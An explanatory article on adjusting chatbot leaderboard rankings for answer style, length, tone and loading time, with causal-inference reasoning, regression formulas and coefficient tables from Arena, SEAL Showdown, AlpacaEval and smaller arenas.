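Arena, Scale AI, and Wu and colleagues all describe style as a confounder. In causal inference the word has a narrower meaning, which *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) explains with medical examples. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Age is a confounder in a study of whether Alzheimer's disease shortens life, because older people are more likely both to have the disease and to die. A mediator lies between cause and outcome. Diet may be a mediator between poverty and heart disease, because poverty may affect diet, which may affect the heart.

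For a comparison of models, the two patterns look like this:

- Confounder: model ← task → vote
- Mediator: model → style → vote

The task can confound a comparison between models when visitors choose the models themselves, as they did in 19% of the votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed from Compar:IA, a French government arena. Someone with a programming question may pick a model known for its code, so the task influences both which model appears and whether it wins. Drawing the models at random stops the task from influencing which model appears.

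Style is a mediator rather than a confounder, because the model influences the length of its answer. A site draws the models before either of them writes anything, so length can't influence which model appears.

Much of the confusion comes from switching between two questions. If we ask whether length itself wins votes, length is the supposed cause, and content and model identity are confounders. If we ask which model is better, the model is the supposed cause and length is a mediator. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) calls length a "confounder" in one place and an undesirable mediator in another.

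The distinction between confounders and mediators matters because the calculation is the same for both. As Schuler and colleagues point out, analysts generally can't tell from statistics alone which role a variable plays, so they have to decide from what they know about how the data arose. Adjusting for a confounder removes a distortion from the model's estimated effect. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect itself, which Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) call "overcontrol bias" in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*. This is a bias only if the analyst wants to measure the whole effect, but adjusting for the mediator is right in principle if the goal is to compare models in the same style.

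### What holding style fixed estimates

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. The drug's total effect, including whatever the aspirin contributes, measures how much good the drug does while patients behave as they do now. But we need the drug's effect at a chosen dose of aspirin, called the controlled direct effect, to decide whether doctors should encourage or discourage aspirin.

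For chatbots, the model takes the place of the drug and style takes the place of aspirin. Against a given opponent, the controlled direct effect of using A instead of B, with style fixed at s, is

P(win if A writes and we set the style to s) − P(win if B writes and we set the style to s)

"Set" means we change the style to s, as the editor did. Selecting battles in which the style happened to be s can give a different result.

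The extended Bradley-Terry model expresses the same idea in log-odds. Suppose A's adjusted strength is 0.2 above B's, A's answers score one unit lower than B's on a measure of formatting, and the coefficient for this measure is 0.6. With the answers as written, A's log-odds of beating B are 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which gives A 40% of the votes. With equal formatting, they are 0.2, which gives A 55%. A would therefore be about 70 points behind B in the raw ranking and 35 points ahead in the adjusted one. The total effect of using A instead of B is −0.4, the sum of a controlled direct effect of 0.2 and an effect of −0.6 through formatting.

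The word "direct" can mislead because it covers everything except the features in the fit. A's 0.2 could come from better facts, a friendlier tone or a kind of layout that nobody measured.

In this model the direct effect is 0.2 whatever style the two answers share, because the style term drops out when the styles match. Pearl notes that this holds for linear systems but not in general. If formatting helped some models more than others, their ranking could depend on the shared style s, just as a ranking of teams can depend on the venue when home advantage differs by team.

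We could also define "the same style" by giving each of A's answers the style that B would have used for that prompt, instead of fixing one style for every prompt. Pearl calls the result a natural direct effect. Dubois and colleagues ask what a model's win rate would be if its outputs were as long as those of a baseline model. Read literally, this is closer to the natural direct effect, although they present their method as an estimate of the controlled direct effect. The choice between the two doesn't change the log-odds as long as style has the same effect for every model.

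Estimating a controlled direct effect takes stronger assumptions than estimating a total effect. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, lists two assumptions: no unmeasured factor influences both the cause and the outcome, and none influences both the mediator and the outcome. Drawing models at random satisfies the first but not the second. Content is an obvious threat to the second because it can influence both the style or length of a response and the vote.

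Suppose model A usually writes short answers and model B long ones, and either model occasionally adds a useful tip, which makes its answer longer. When their answers are the same length, A's is long for A and probably contains a tip, while B's is ordinary for B and probably doesn't. A will therefore win more of these comparisons even if the two models are equally good. Cinelli and colleagues show that in a linear model of this kind, adjustment can produce an apparent direct effect when the true one is zero, while the unadjusted estimate of the total effect remains correct.

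### The case for adjusting

Style is easy to change. Dubois and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard judged by a language model, by comparing a version of GPT-4 with itself. When told to be concise, the model won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers, and when told to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. Adjusting for length changed these figures to 41.9% and 51.6%. A ranking that depends heavily on a line anyone can add to a prompt is a poor guide to which model to choose.

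Developers also have a reason to exploit whatever voters like. In April 2025, LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model customised "to optimize for human preference". If longer answers win, every developer has an incentive to train models to write them, and users have more to read whether or not they learn more. Adjusting the ranking for length weakens that incentive.

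### The case for leaving preferences alone

The raw ranking is based on choices people made between answers they saw. If models are drawn at random, it requires no assumption about why longer answers win. Adjustment replaces those choices with predictions about answers that nobody wrote, and someone must decide which of the voters' reasons shouldn't count. Some of those reasons may be legitimate, as when a voter picks B because its numbered steps are easier to follow while holding a kettle.

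People also choose AI products partly for their style. Caoui points out that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after releasing the more capable GPT-5, because many users still preferred the older model's style.

This case is strongest when people will read the answers as the model wrote them, and weakest when the person using the ranking can easily change the style. Huang and colleagues report that Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, so someone choosing a chatbot for personal use should look at the raw ranking too. In the second stage of their experiment, the best agent-trained model and NVIDIA's version were again level after adjustment. But in a short extra round where people saw the answers as written, NVIDIA's version won 39 battles against the agent-trained model and lost 18. That is a good reason for an ordinary user to pick NVIDIA's version, but a much weaker one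 for a developer who plans to rewrite the output.

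## Measuring style and fitting the adjusted model

To compare models as if they all wrote in the same style, a leaderboard first has to measure style. In August 2024 LMSYS chose four features: an answer's length and its numbers of headers, list items and bold phrases. Each feature adds one column to the regression that estimates the models' strengths, as the venue did for the baseball teams.

### From two answers to four contrasts

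Software splits each answer into tokens and counts them, then counts the headers, list items and bold phrases in its Markdown. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two counts by their sum:

contrast = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

The contrast changes sign when A and B swap places, as the Bradley-Terry model requires, and always lies between −1 and 1. The last step before the fit is to standardise the contrast by dividing it by its standard deviation across all battles. One unit then represents a typical difference in that feature, so the coefficients for length and headers are comparable.

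In this invented battle, A's answer is shorter and plainer than B's. The standard deviations are invented too.

| Feature | A | B | Contrast | Standard deviation | Standardised contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 300 | 500 | −0.25 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| List items | 4 | 6 | −0.20 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Headers | 0 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.60 | −1.67 |
| Bold phrases | 2 | 6 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |

Standardising normally also subtracts the average contrast. Subtracting a non-zero average breaks the sign rule because it gives one side of the screen a small fixed advantage. If the site places models on the left or right at random, the average is close to zero and the advantage is negligible.

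The counting rules need care. Huang and colleagues, who followed Arena's method in RSI Arena, remove code blocks before they count formatting, because Python comments start with #, as headers do, and would otherwise count as headers. Wu and colleagues describe simpler rules for MedArena. They count every # as a header, every hyphen or asterisk followed by a space as a list item, and every double asterisk as bold text. Taken literally, these rules miss numbered lists and count a third-level header, which starts with ###, three times. They also count many bold phrases as list items, because the closing double asterisk is often followed by a space.

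### Plain, relative and capped differences

LMSYS divides by the sum because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one. An answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, while 520 tokens and 500 are almost the same length. Scale AI uses the plain difference instead. Length-controlled AlpacaEval divides the difference by its standard deviation and then applies the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. With an assumed standard deviation of 200 tokens, the three methods give:

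| Lengths in tokens | Plain difference | Relative contrast | tanh contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 against 20 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 520 against 500 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 against 500 | 500 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

The plain difference and the tanh contrast both treat the first two rows as equal. The tanh contrast limits the influence of very large differences. At 1,000 tokens against 500 it is already near its maximum, so a 3,000-token answer would barely increase it. The relative contrast depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. Doubling the length gives 0.33 whether the shorter answer has 20 tokens or 2,000, and a tenfold ratio gives 0.82.

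Each choice involves an assumption about how voters respond to length. With the relative contrast, adding a second sentence to a one-sentence answer has the same effect as adding a second page to a one-page answer, while with the plain difference, the second page has a far larger effect. Under all three, extra length always pushes votes in the same direction, so none of them can represent voters who prefer 400 tokens to either 100 or 2,000. An analyst who suspects such a preference can add a term for the difference between the two answers' squared lengths.

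### Zeros and follow-up questions

If neither answer has any headers, the relative contrast is zero divided by zero. Huang and colleagues set it to 0, which is reasonable because the answers don't differ in headers. One header against none is a harder case because it gives a contrast of 1, the same as 30 headers against none. Similarly, a single bold word can count as much as an answer covered in bold text. Adding 1 to the sum in the denominator lowers the contrast to 0.5 for one header against none, but only to 0.97 for 30 against none. It also makes the contrast 0 when both counts are zero.

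In a conversation with several turns, the visitor votes once on the whole exchange, so each feature has to be combined across turns. Huang and colleagues add up each feature over every turn. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied the release of 140,000 conversations from 2025, also describes total counts for each conversation. Totals give long turns more influence than averaging the contrasts from each turn would. If A writes 100 tokens and then 900, while B writes 300 both times, each writes three times as much as the other in one turn, so the two contrasts average to zero. The totals are 1,000 and 600, which give A a contrast of 0.25.

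On Arena, a visitor can also continue the conversation after voting. Two new models then respond, both with the winning answer as context. About 30% of the votes that LMArena analysed came from these later rounds. The counts should exclude the earlier text because both sides share it. If the new answers have 200 and 100 tokens, their contrast is 0.33, but including 1,000 tokens of shared text on each side would shrink it to 0.04.

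### Fitting strengths and style together

With four style features, the model becomes

log-odds that A beats B = a − b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + c₄x₄

where each x is a standardised contrast and each c is its style coefficient.

The fit has to estimate the strengths and style coefficients together because the effects of a model's strength and its habitual style overlap. Suppose A and B meet 160 times. A's answer is longer in 120 battles, and A wins 72 of them, for odds of 3 to 2. A's answer is shorter in the other 40, and A wins 16, for odds of 2 to 3. If the contrast is +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, equal strengths and a length coefficient of 0.405 reproduce both results exactly. A fit without the length column uses only A's total of 88 wins in 160 and puts A 35 points ahead. If an analyst fixed that lead first and then estimated the effect of length, the coefficient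 would be too low, at 0.31, because the first fit had already attributed part of that effect to A's strength. The 35-point lead would also stay in the ranking.

When votes are scarce, a small penalty on large values keeps the estimates stable. Huang and colleagues, with 795 usable votes in their first stage, apply the same penalty to strengths and style coefficients. Because of this penalty, standardising the style features changes the ratings as well as the units of the coefficients. A feature on a smaller scale needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect, so the penalty shrinks that coefficient more. Without a penalty, doubling a contrast would halve its coefficient and leave every strength unchanged.

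Arena's weights, which reduce the influence of common kinds of battle, apply to the whole fit, so rare pairings have more influence on the style coefficients as well as on the strengths. The weighting also reduces precision somewhat. If three pairs of models have 100, 400 and 70 battles and each pair receives the same total weight, the 570 votes give about as much precision as 336 equally weighted ones. When Arena introduced its current weights in July 2025, it reported wider intervals and more ties, especially on leaderboards with few votes.

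### What a coefficient of 0.249 means

LMSYS published these coefficients in August 2024, from three fits with different sets of features:

| Features in the fit | Length | List items | Headers | Bold phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Converting 0.249 into rating points requires knowing its scale. In LMSYS's formula, the style term goes directly into the logistic function, so the coefficient is in natural log-odds. Huang and colleagues use a formula that follows Arena's. They multiply the strengths by ln 10 to match the rating scale but leave the style coefficients in natural log-odds, and they list Arena's 0.249 beside their own coefficients.

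Being one standard deviation longer on the relative measure therefore multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. Against an equally strong model with the same formatting, the longer answer would win 56% of the time. This length advantage equals 0.249 × 173.7, or 43 rating points. Multiplying by 400 instead, as if the coefficient were in base-10 log odds, would wrongly give 100 points. The coefficients for list items, headers and bold phrases correspond to 5, 4 and 3 points.

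LMSYS's post doesn't give the standard deviation of the length contrast, so we can't calculate from 0.249 alone how many points a doubling in length is worth. It would be worth 48 points if the standard deviation were 0.30, as in the invented battle, and 32 points if it were 0.45. A leaderboard that publishes standardised coefficients should publish the standard deviations with them.

With the 2024 coefficients, the style differences in the invented battle lower A's log-odds by 0.279, or 48 rating points. A would win 43% of such battles against an equally strong B. Length accounts for about three quarters of the total, even though the standardised contrasts for headers and bold phrases are larger.

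LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant feature, and a comparison of the fits supports this. Adding length to the formatting-only fit cuts the coefficient for list items by nearly three quarters and the one for bold phrases by two thirds, while adding formatting to the length-only fit barely changes the coefficient for length. Formatted answers tend to be longer, so a fit without length attributes to formatting some of the votes that length would explain. In the same way, the length coefficient could include the effect of any feature that tends to come with length and is missing from the fit.

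### Which models moved in 2024

The adjustment changed the order of some well-known models. The table shows their ranks on the overall leaderboard under each version of the fit. Models with overlapping intervals can share a rank.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
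| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini were smaller, cheaper versions of OpenAI's and xAI's main models, and many users had doubted that they belonged so close to the top. After the adjustment, both fell behind larger models from Anthropic and Meta. Agreement with users' impressions is weak evidence that the adjustment was right, since LMSYS opened its post with the complaint that Claude ranked too low.

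Claude 3 Opus rose eight places when the fit adjusted only for formatting and six when it also adjusted for length. Its answers are plain, so the larger formatting coefficients in the first fit probably raised its score too much. LMSYS described Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, although it ranked sixth both before and after adjustment. It had shared sixth place with GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, which both dropped below it.

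On the hardest prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th, Grok-2-mini fell from 5th to 13th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st, and Llama 3.1 405B rose from 4th to 3rd.

### Intervals for adjusted ratings

Arena originally calculated its confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which draws a new set of battles at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refits the statistical model. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of an AI model's ratings form its interval. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions. Wu and colleagues used 100, so only two or three results fall beyond each end of the interval and its limits are rough.

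Since July 2025 Arena has used a formula that needs only one fit. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that with enough battles the errors in the estimates are close to normally distributed. The usual formula for their variances is

V = H⁻¹ S H⁻¹

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which the software minimises. It measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the estimates move away from their best values. S measures how strongly individual battles pull the estimates in different directions. Each battle's vector of first derivatives is multiplied by its own transpose, and S is the sum of the results. Both matrices include any weights on the battles.

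The diagonal of V contains the variance of each estimate. In the sample ranking from July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's variance is 10.85, so its standard error is 3.29 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives an interval of 6.5 points on either side of its rating of 1124. Arena compared the two methods and found their intervals were very close.

An adjusted rating also depends on the style coefficients, which are uncertain. The bootstrap accounts for this uncertainty if every repetition re-estimates the coefficients, and the formula does if H and S include the style columns. An analyst who borrows coefficients from another leaderboard and treats them as exact will usually get intervals that are too narrow. Neither method, in its basic form, accounts for the dependence between votes from the same person. Resampling voters instead of battles corrects this in the bootstrap, and summing each voter's derivatives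 before calculating S corrects it in the formula.

### Arena's adjusted ranking today

LMArena has since released Arena-Rank, an open-source package that contains the current code. It fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and a version with extra covariates, which produces the adjusted leaderboards. One of its example notebooks reproduces the style adjustment. The package takes prepared data as input, so an analyst can count features once and then fit many versions of the model. LMArena reports that the package runs more than 30 times as fast as the earlier code, partly because it no longer uses the bootstrap.

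The adjusted ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025, except on the search leaderboard since August 2025. In 2026 Arena released the full history of its leaderboards as a public dataset. Four of its ten arenas (text, vision, search and documents) have both adjusted and unadjusted versions, so anyone can check how far the adjustment moves a model on a given date, while the arenas for web development, images and video have only one version. The tracking site LLM Reference listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (High) first in the adjusted text ranking of 28 October 2026.

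The style coefficients seem to have changed little during the first year. LMArena found them fairly stable in its 2025 data, and the length coefficient was 0.238 in an Arena fit from April 2025, compared with 0.249 in August 2024. The models had changed considerably between those dates, which suggests that the preference for longer answers didn't depend on a few particular models.

### Emoji and tone

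The April 2025 fit came from Chen and colleagues, who had noticed that newer models sounded more emotional than older ones. They added the number of emoji in each answer and a measure of its tone. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five categories from "very negative" to "very positive". They instructed it to ignore whether the subject itself was cheerful or sad.

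| Feature | With length and formatting | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Every answer has exactly one tone, so the votes can determine only differences between tones, as with model strengths. Voters favoured positive answers over neutral ones, and neutral over negative. Emoji had almost no effect once the fit included tone. The gap between positive and neutral answers shrinks when the fit includes length and formatting, probably because positive answers tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

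The difference is larger in the raw win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these figures don't adjust for which models wrote the answers, and strong models may have written more positive ones. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of these cases came from visitors who had asked the chatbot to insult them, so a harsh answer was the right one. A single coefficient for tone applies equally to every prompt, so it can't account for such requests.

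Adjusting for tone and emoji as well as the original four features lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and Llama 4 Maverick Experimental, the version that Meta had customised to please voters, and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fixed list of features may not be enough for models like Maverick Experimental, because training on human preferences can reinforce habits that win votes even if the developer doesn't know what they are. An analyst can adjust for these habits only once someone has noticed them and found a way to measure them. Further adjustments could cover flattery, confidence, humour or ending with a question.

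Anastasios Angelopoulos, one of Arena's founders, told Latent Space, a publication about AI engineering, that Arena could also adjust for cost or for a model's number of parameters. Both would need a different method from style. A model's size never varies between battles, so an analyst would have to estimate the models' strengths first and then compare them with the models' sizes. The cost of an answer does vary between battles, but mostly because longer answers cost more.

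### Loading time in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) adjusts for differences between the two answers in token count, number of Markdown elements, and loading time. Battles in SEAL Showdown interrupt an ordinary chat, and one of the two answers always comes from the model the person was already using. The fit therefore includes a column for that model's advantage. It also includes a constant for any advantage of appearing on the left.

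Longer answers won more often. The left-hand answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The remaining 13% are presumably ties. Without them, the longer answer won about 77% of votes, which corresponds to a gap of about 210 rating points. Some of that gap must reflect differences in the models' strengths, which the raw percentages don't account for. Scale AI doesn't publish its style coefficients, so we can't compare its adjusted effect with Arena's.

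Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. These two models wrote the longest answers on average. With all three adjustments, Flash rose to eighth, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat took first place.

Surprisingly, answers that took longer to load won more often. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. Models may also spend longer on a problem when the extra work improves the answer, in which case loading time partly measures quality. Either way, the adjustment lowers the scores of slow models. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second place to seventh. It placed third when Scale AI adjusted for all three features.

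The adjustment for speed favours fast models only because voters appeared to prefer slow ones. It estimates how votes would change if both answers took equally long to load. Most buyers would prefer a faster answer of the same quality, but the adjustment doesn't measure how much a shorter wait is worth to them.

### Coefficients from two smaller arenas

RSI Arena and MedArena both use relative, standardised contrasts, so their coefficients are roughly comparable with Arena's. MedArena also adjusts for whether an answer cites sources. RSI Arena estimated its coefficients separately for each of its two stages, from 795 and 1,096 votes. Brackets show 95% intervals.

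| Leaderboard | Length | List items | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| RSI Arena, stage 1 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) |
| RSI Arena, stage 2 | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |
| MedArena | 0.118 (−0.073 to 0.322) | −0.399 (−0.751 to −0.053) | 0.085 (−0.057 to 0.219) | 0.631 (0.297 to 1.008) |

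The results for length are compatible with Arena's. All three intervals include 0.249, although the one for RSI Arena's second stage barely does. Wu and colleagues conclude that length doesn't contribute meaningfully to clinicians' preferences because their estimate isn't significantly different from zero, but their interval also includes effects larger than Arena's. MedArena's 1,571 votes are too few to tell whether clinicians care about length less than the public does or just as much.

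The formatting results disagree. Lists help in RSI Arena and hurt in MedArena, and none of these intervals includes Arena's 0.031. Clinicians may really dislike long lists, but MedArena's counting rules could also explain the result there. If many bold phrases also count as list items, the two columns overlap, and a large positive coefficient for one can accompany a negative coefficient for the other.

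Individual coefficients are unstable even when the counts are correct, because the style features are correlated: answers with many bold phrases tend to be long and have lists as well. Between RSI Arena's two stages, the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.223 to almost zero, while the one for length more than doubled. Yet an answer one standard deviation higher on all four features would gain 118 rating points in the first stage and 126 in the second. The votes give a better estimate of the features' combined effect than of each feature's contribution. This may be good enough for a ranking, as long as models that write long answers also format them heavily. The adjusted rating of a model with long, plain answers depends much more on how the fit divides the effect among the features.

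The adjustment had a large effect on RSI Arena's ratings. In the first stage, it shrank the gap between the best and worst of the ten agent-trained models from 365 points to 208. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which wrote very short answers, gained 91 points but stayed last. The best agent-trained model, built by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, lost 66 points. Its adjusted rating was level with that of NVIDIA's own version, but either could have been well ahead, given the wide intervals (1040 to 1154 for the agent's model and 990 to 1200 for NVIDIA's).

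In the second stage, the median length of the Astra-trained model's answers fell from 519 tokens to 305, and the adjustment raised its rating by 20 points instead of lowering it. The adjustment lowered the rating of NVIDIA's version, which hadn't changed, by 80 points.

In MedArena, the ratings before and after adjustment had a correlation of 0.96, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that the ranking is stable. But when the best and worst models are 300 points apart, the correlation can easily be that high even if the order near the top changes. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 46 points, enough for GPT-4o to overtake it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 and remained second from last.

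## Adjusting for length when a language model is the judge

Votes from people are slow to collect, and even a thousand of them can leave wide intervals, as in RSI Arena and MedArena. A language model can judge thousands of pairs of answers cheaply, so developers often use one to test models that are still in development. But LLM judges, like people, favour longer answers. The best-known correction is length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced a few months before Arena began adjusting for style.

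### One opponent for every model

AlpacaEval has a fixed set of 805 instructions. Each tested model answers all of them, as does a baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these 805 probabilities, and the baseline scores 50% against itself.

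AlpacaEval did not adjust for length at first, because people showed a similar bias in the data its developers had analysed. Once it became a public leaderboard, however, models could exploit the judge's bias in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

### The formula

The correction is a logistic regression with three terms:

log-odds that the model beats the baseline = θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ

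Here d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The other symbols are numbers that the fit estimates:

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's strength relative to the baseline | For each model |
| φ | How much extra length helps this model | For each model |
| ψ | How closely this model's results follow the instruction's difficulty | For each model |
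| γ | How easy the baseline is to beat on this instruction | For each instruction, shared by all models |

The instruction term is there to make the estimates more precise. For example, the baseline may be much stronger at coding than at other tasks, and accounting for this leaves less unexplained variation in the results.

For a leaderboard with 128 models, the fit estimates 3 × 128 + 805 = 1,189 parameters from about 103,000 judgements. The first stage estimates the difficulty of every instruction from all the models together, with ψ fixed at 1. The second stage keeps those difficulties and estimates θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of earlier ones.

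To get the length-controlled win rate, the software sets the length term to zero, predicts the probability of winning on each instruction and averages the predictions.

### A worked prediction

Suppose a model has θ = −0.4, φ = 0.8 and ψ = 1, and s is 200 tokens. The model writes 300 tokens more than the baseline on the first of two instructions and 100 fewer on the second.

| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 |
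|---|---|---|
| Strength (θ) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Difficulty (ψ × γ) | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Length (φ × tanh(d / s)) | +0.72 | −0.37 |
| Predicted chance of winning as written | 69.5% | 21.9% |
| Predicted chance at equal length | 52.5% | 28.9% |

Removing the length term lowers the log-odds for the first instruction from 0.82 to 0.10 and raises those for the second from −1.27 to −0.90. The average win rate over the two instructions drops from 45.7% to 40.7%.

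This correction removes only what a model appears to gain from length. If a model's longer answers win no more often than its shorter ones, φ is zero and its score stays the same, even if its answers are long. Researchers still sometimes describe the correction as a penalty for long answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), for example, suggests that the correction explains the low AlpacaEval score of a model whose training had made its answers about 200 characters longer.

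### Separate coefficients and a shared one

Arena uses one length coefficient for every model, and likens the length difference to an extra competitor with its own score. Votes from many different pairings of models all help to estimate that coefficient. AlpacaEval compares each model with a single opponent 805 times, and the fit has to estimate both the model's strength and its own length coefficient from those results. Each coefficient is therefore less precise, but having one per model lets length matter more for some models than for others.

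Separate coefficients also let the models' ranking depend on the length of the baseline's answers, just as separate home advantages let teams rank differently at home and away. Suppose A has log-odds of −0.4 at equal length and a φ of 0.8, while B has −0.2 and 0.2. B ranks higher when both models write as much as the baseline. If both wrote one standard deviation more than the baseline, A's log-odds would be 0.21 and B's −0.05, so A would rank higher.

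Dubois and colleagues also use the fitted coefficients to predict win rates between any two models on the leaderboard. Each model was compared only with the baseline, so the predictions rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption that the log-odds of A beating B equal the log-odds of A beating the baseline plus those of the baseline beating B. On Arena, direct battles between models can test this assumption.

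### Asking for more or fewer words

The test that compared GPT-4 Turbo with concise and detailed versions of itself was part of a larger experiment in 2024. Dubois and colleagues also asked five other models either to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows these five models' win rates in per cent.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: adjusted | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: adjusted | Detailed: raw | Detailed: adjusted |
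|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

In the raw scores, asking Claude 2.1 for detail was enough to lift it above the ordinary versions of Mixtral and the June GPT-4. The correction removed nearly all of the effect of such requests for Mixtral but much less of it for Claude, whose concise and detailed versions were still 12 points apart, down from 15. Across the six models, the standard deviation among the concise, ordinary and detailed versions fell from an average of 26% of a model's win rate to 10%.

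Some of the remaining difference may reflect a real difference in quality. A model prompted to be brief may omit a useful step despite the instruction to keep necessary information, and a good adjustment should still let that omission lower the score.

The correction also reordered the leaderboard. The June GPT-4, whose answers averaged little more than half the length of the baseline's, rose 20 places. Several open models tuned on preference data fell eight places each. Dubois and colleagues say these drops are consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

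### Truncated answers

A regression-based correction creates a new way to cheat. A developer could keep the few answers that are much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The full-length answers would win and the short ones would lose, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length.

Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers from GPT-4. The correction raised the doctored answers' win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. To counter this, they added a weak penalty on large values of φ, so that the fit attributes poor results first to the model's strength and only then to length. The penalty reduced the doctored answers' score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and hardly affected undoctored entries.

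"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" also compares the regression with two simpler corrections. One divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The other averages two win rates, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter answers.

| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation with verbosity | Gain from truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 points |
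| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Dividing by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Averaging longer and shorter groups | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

Averaging the win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's is easy to exploit because a small group counts as much as a large one. If 10 of a model's answers are longer and all win, while the other 795 are shorter and all lose, the raw win rate is 1.2% but the average is 50%. Dividing the win rate by a function of length is the most robust to truncating answers, but the results no longer behave like win rates.

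Researchers still use the regression. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) recommends about 400 items per comparison and finds that the adjusted and raw win rates differ by one or two points. The difference is small because two translations of the same passage are usually similar in length.

### What agreement with human votes can prove

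In 2024, the main evidence for the correction was that it raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A correlation of 1 would mean that both leaderboards ranked the models in the same order. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it was suggestive but could have been chance.

Arena had not yet introduced style adjustment, so Dubois and colleagues were comparing a length-controlled ranking with one that still favored longer answers. Suppose one standard deviation of extra length adds 0.25 to an answer's log-odds of winning when people vote and 0.60 when the LLM judges. The raw LLM ranking then overweights length by 0.35 relative to the human ranking. Removing the whole effect underweights length by 0.25, which is a smaller error, so the correlation with Arena's ranking rises. Removing only 0.35 would raise it further.

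Better agreement with Arena is therefore evidence that length affected the judge's choices more than people's. It doesn't show that people would produce the adjusted ranking if all answers had the same length, because Arena's voters compared answers of different lengths. A more sensible-looking order adds little support, and Zilinskas and colleagues count it only as "face-validity evidence".

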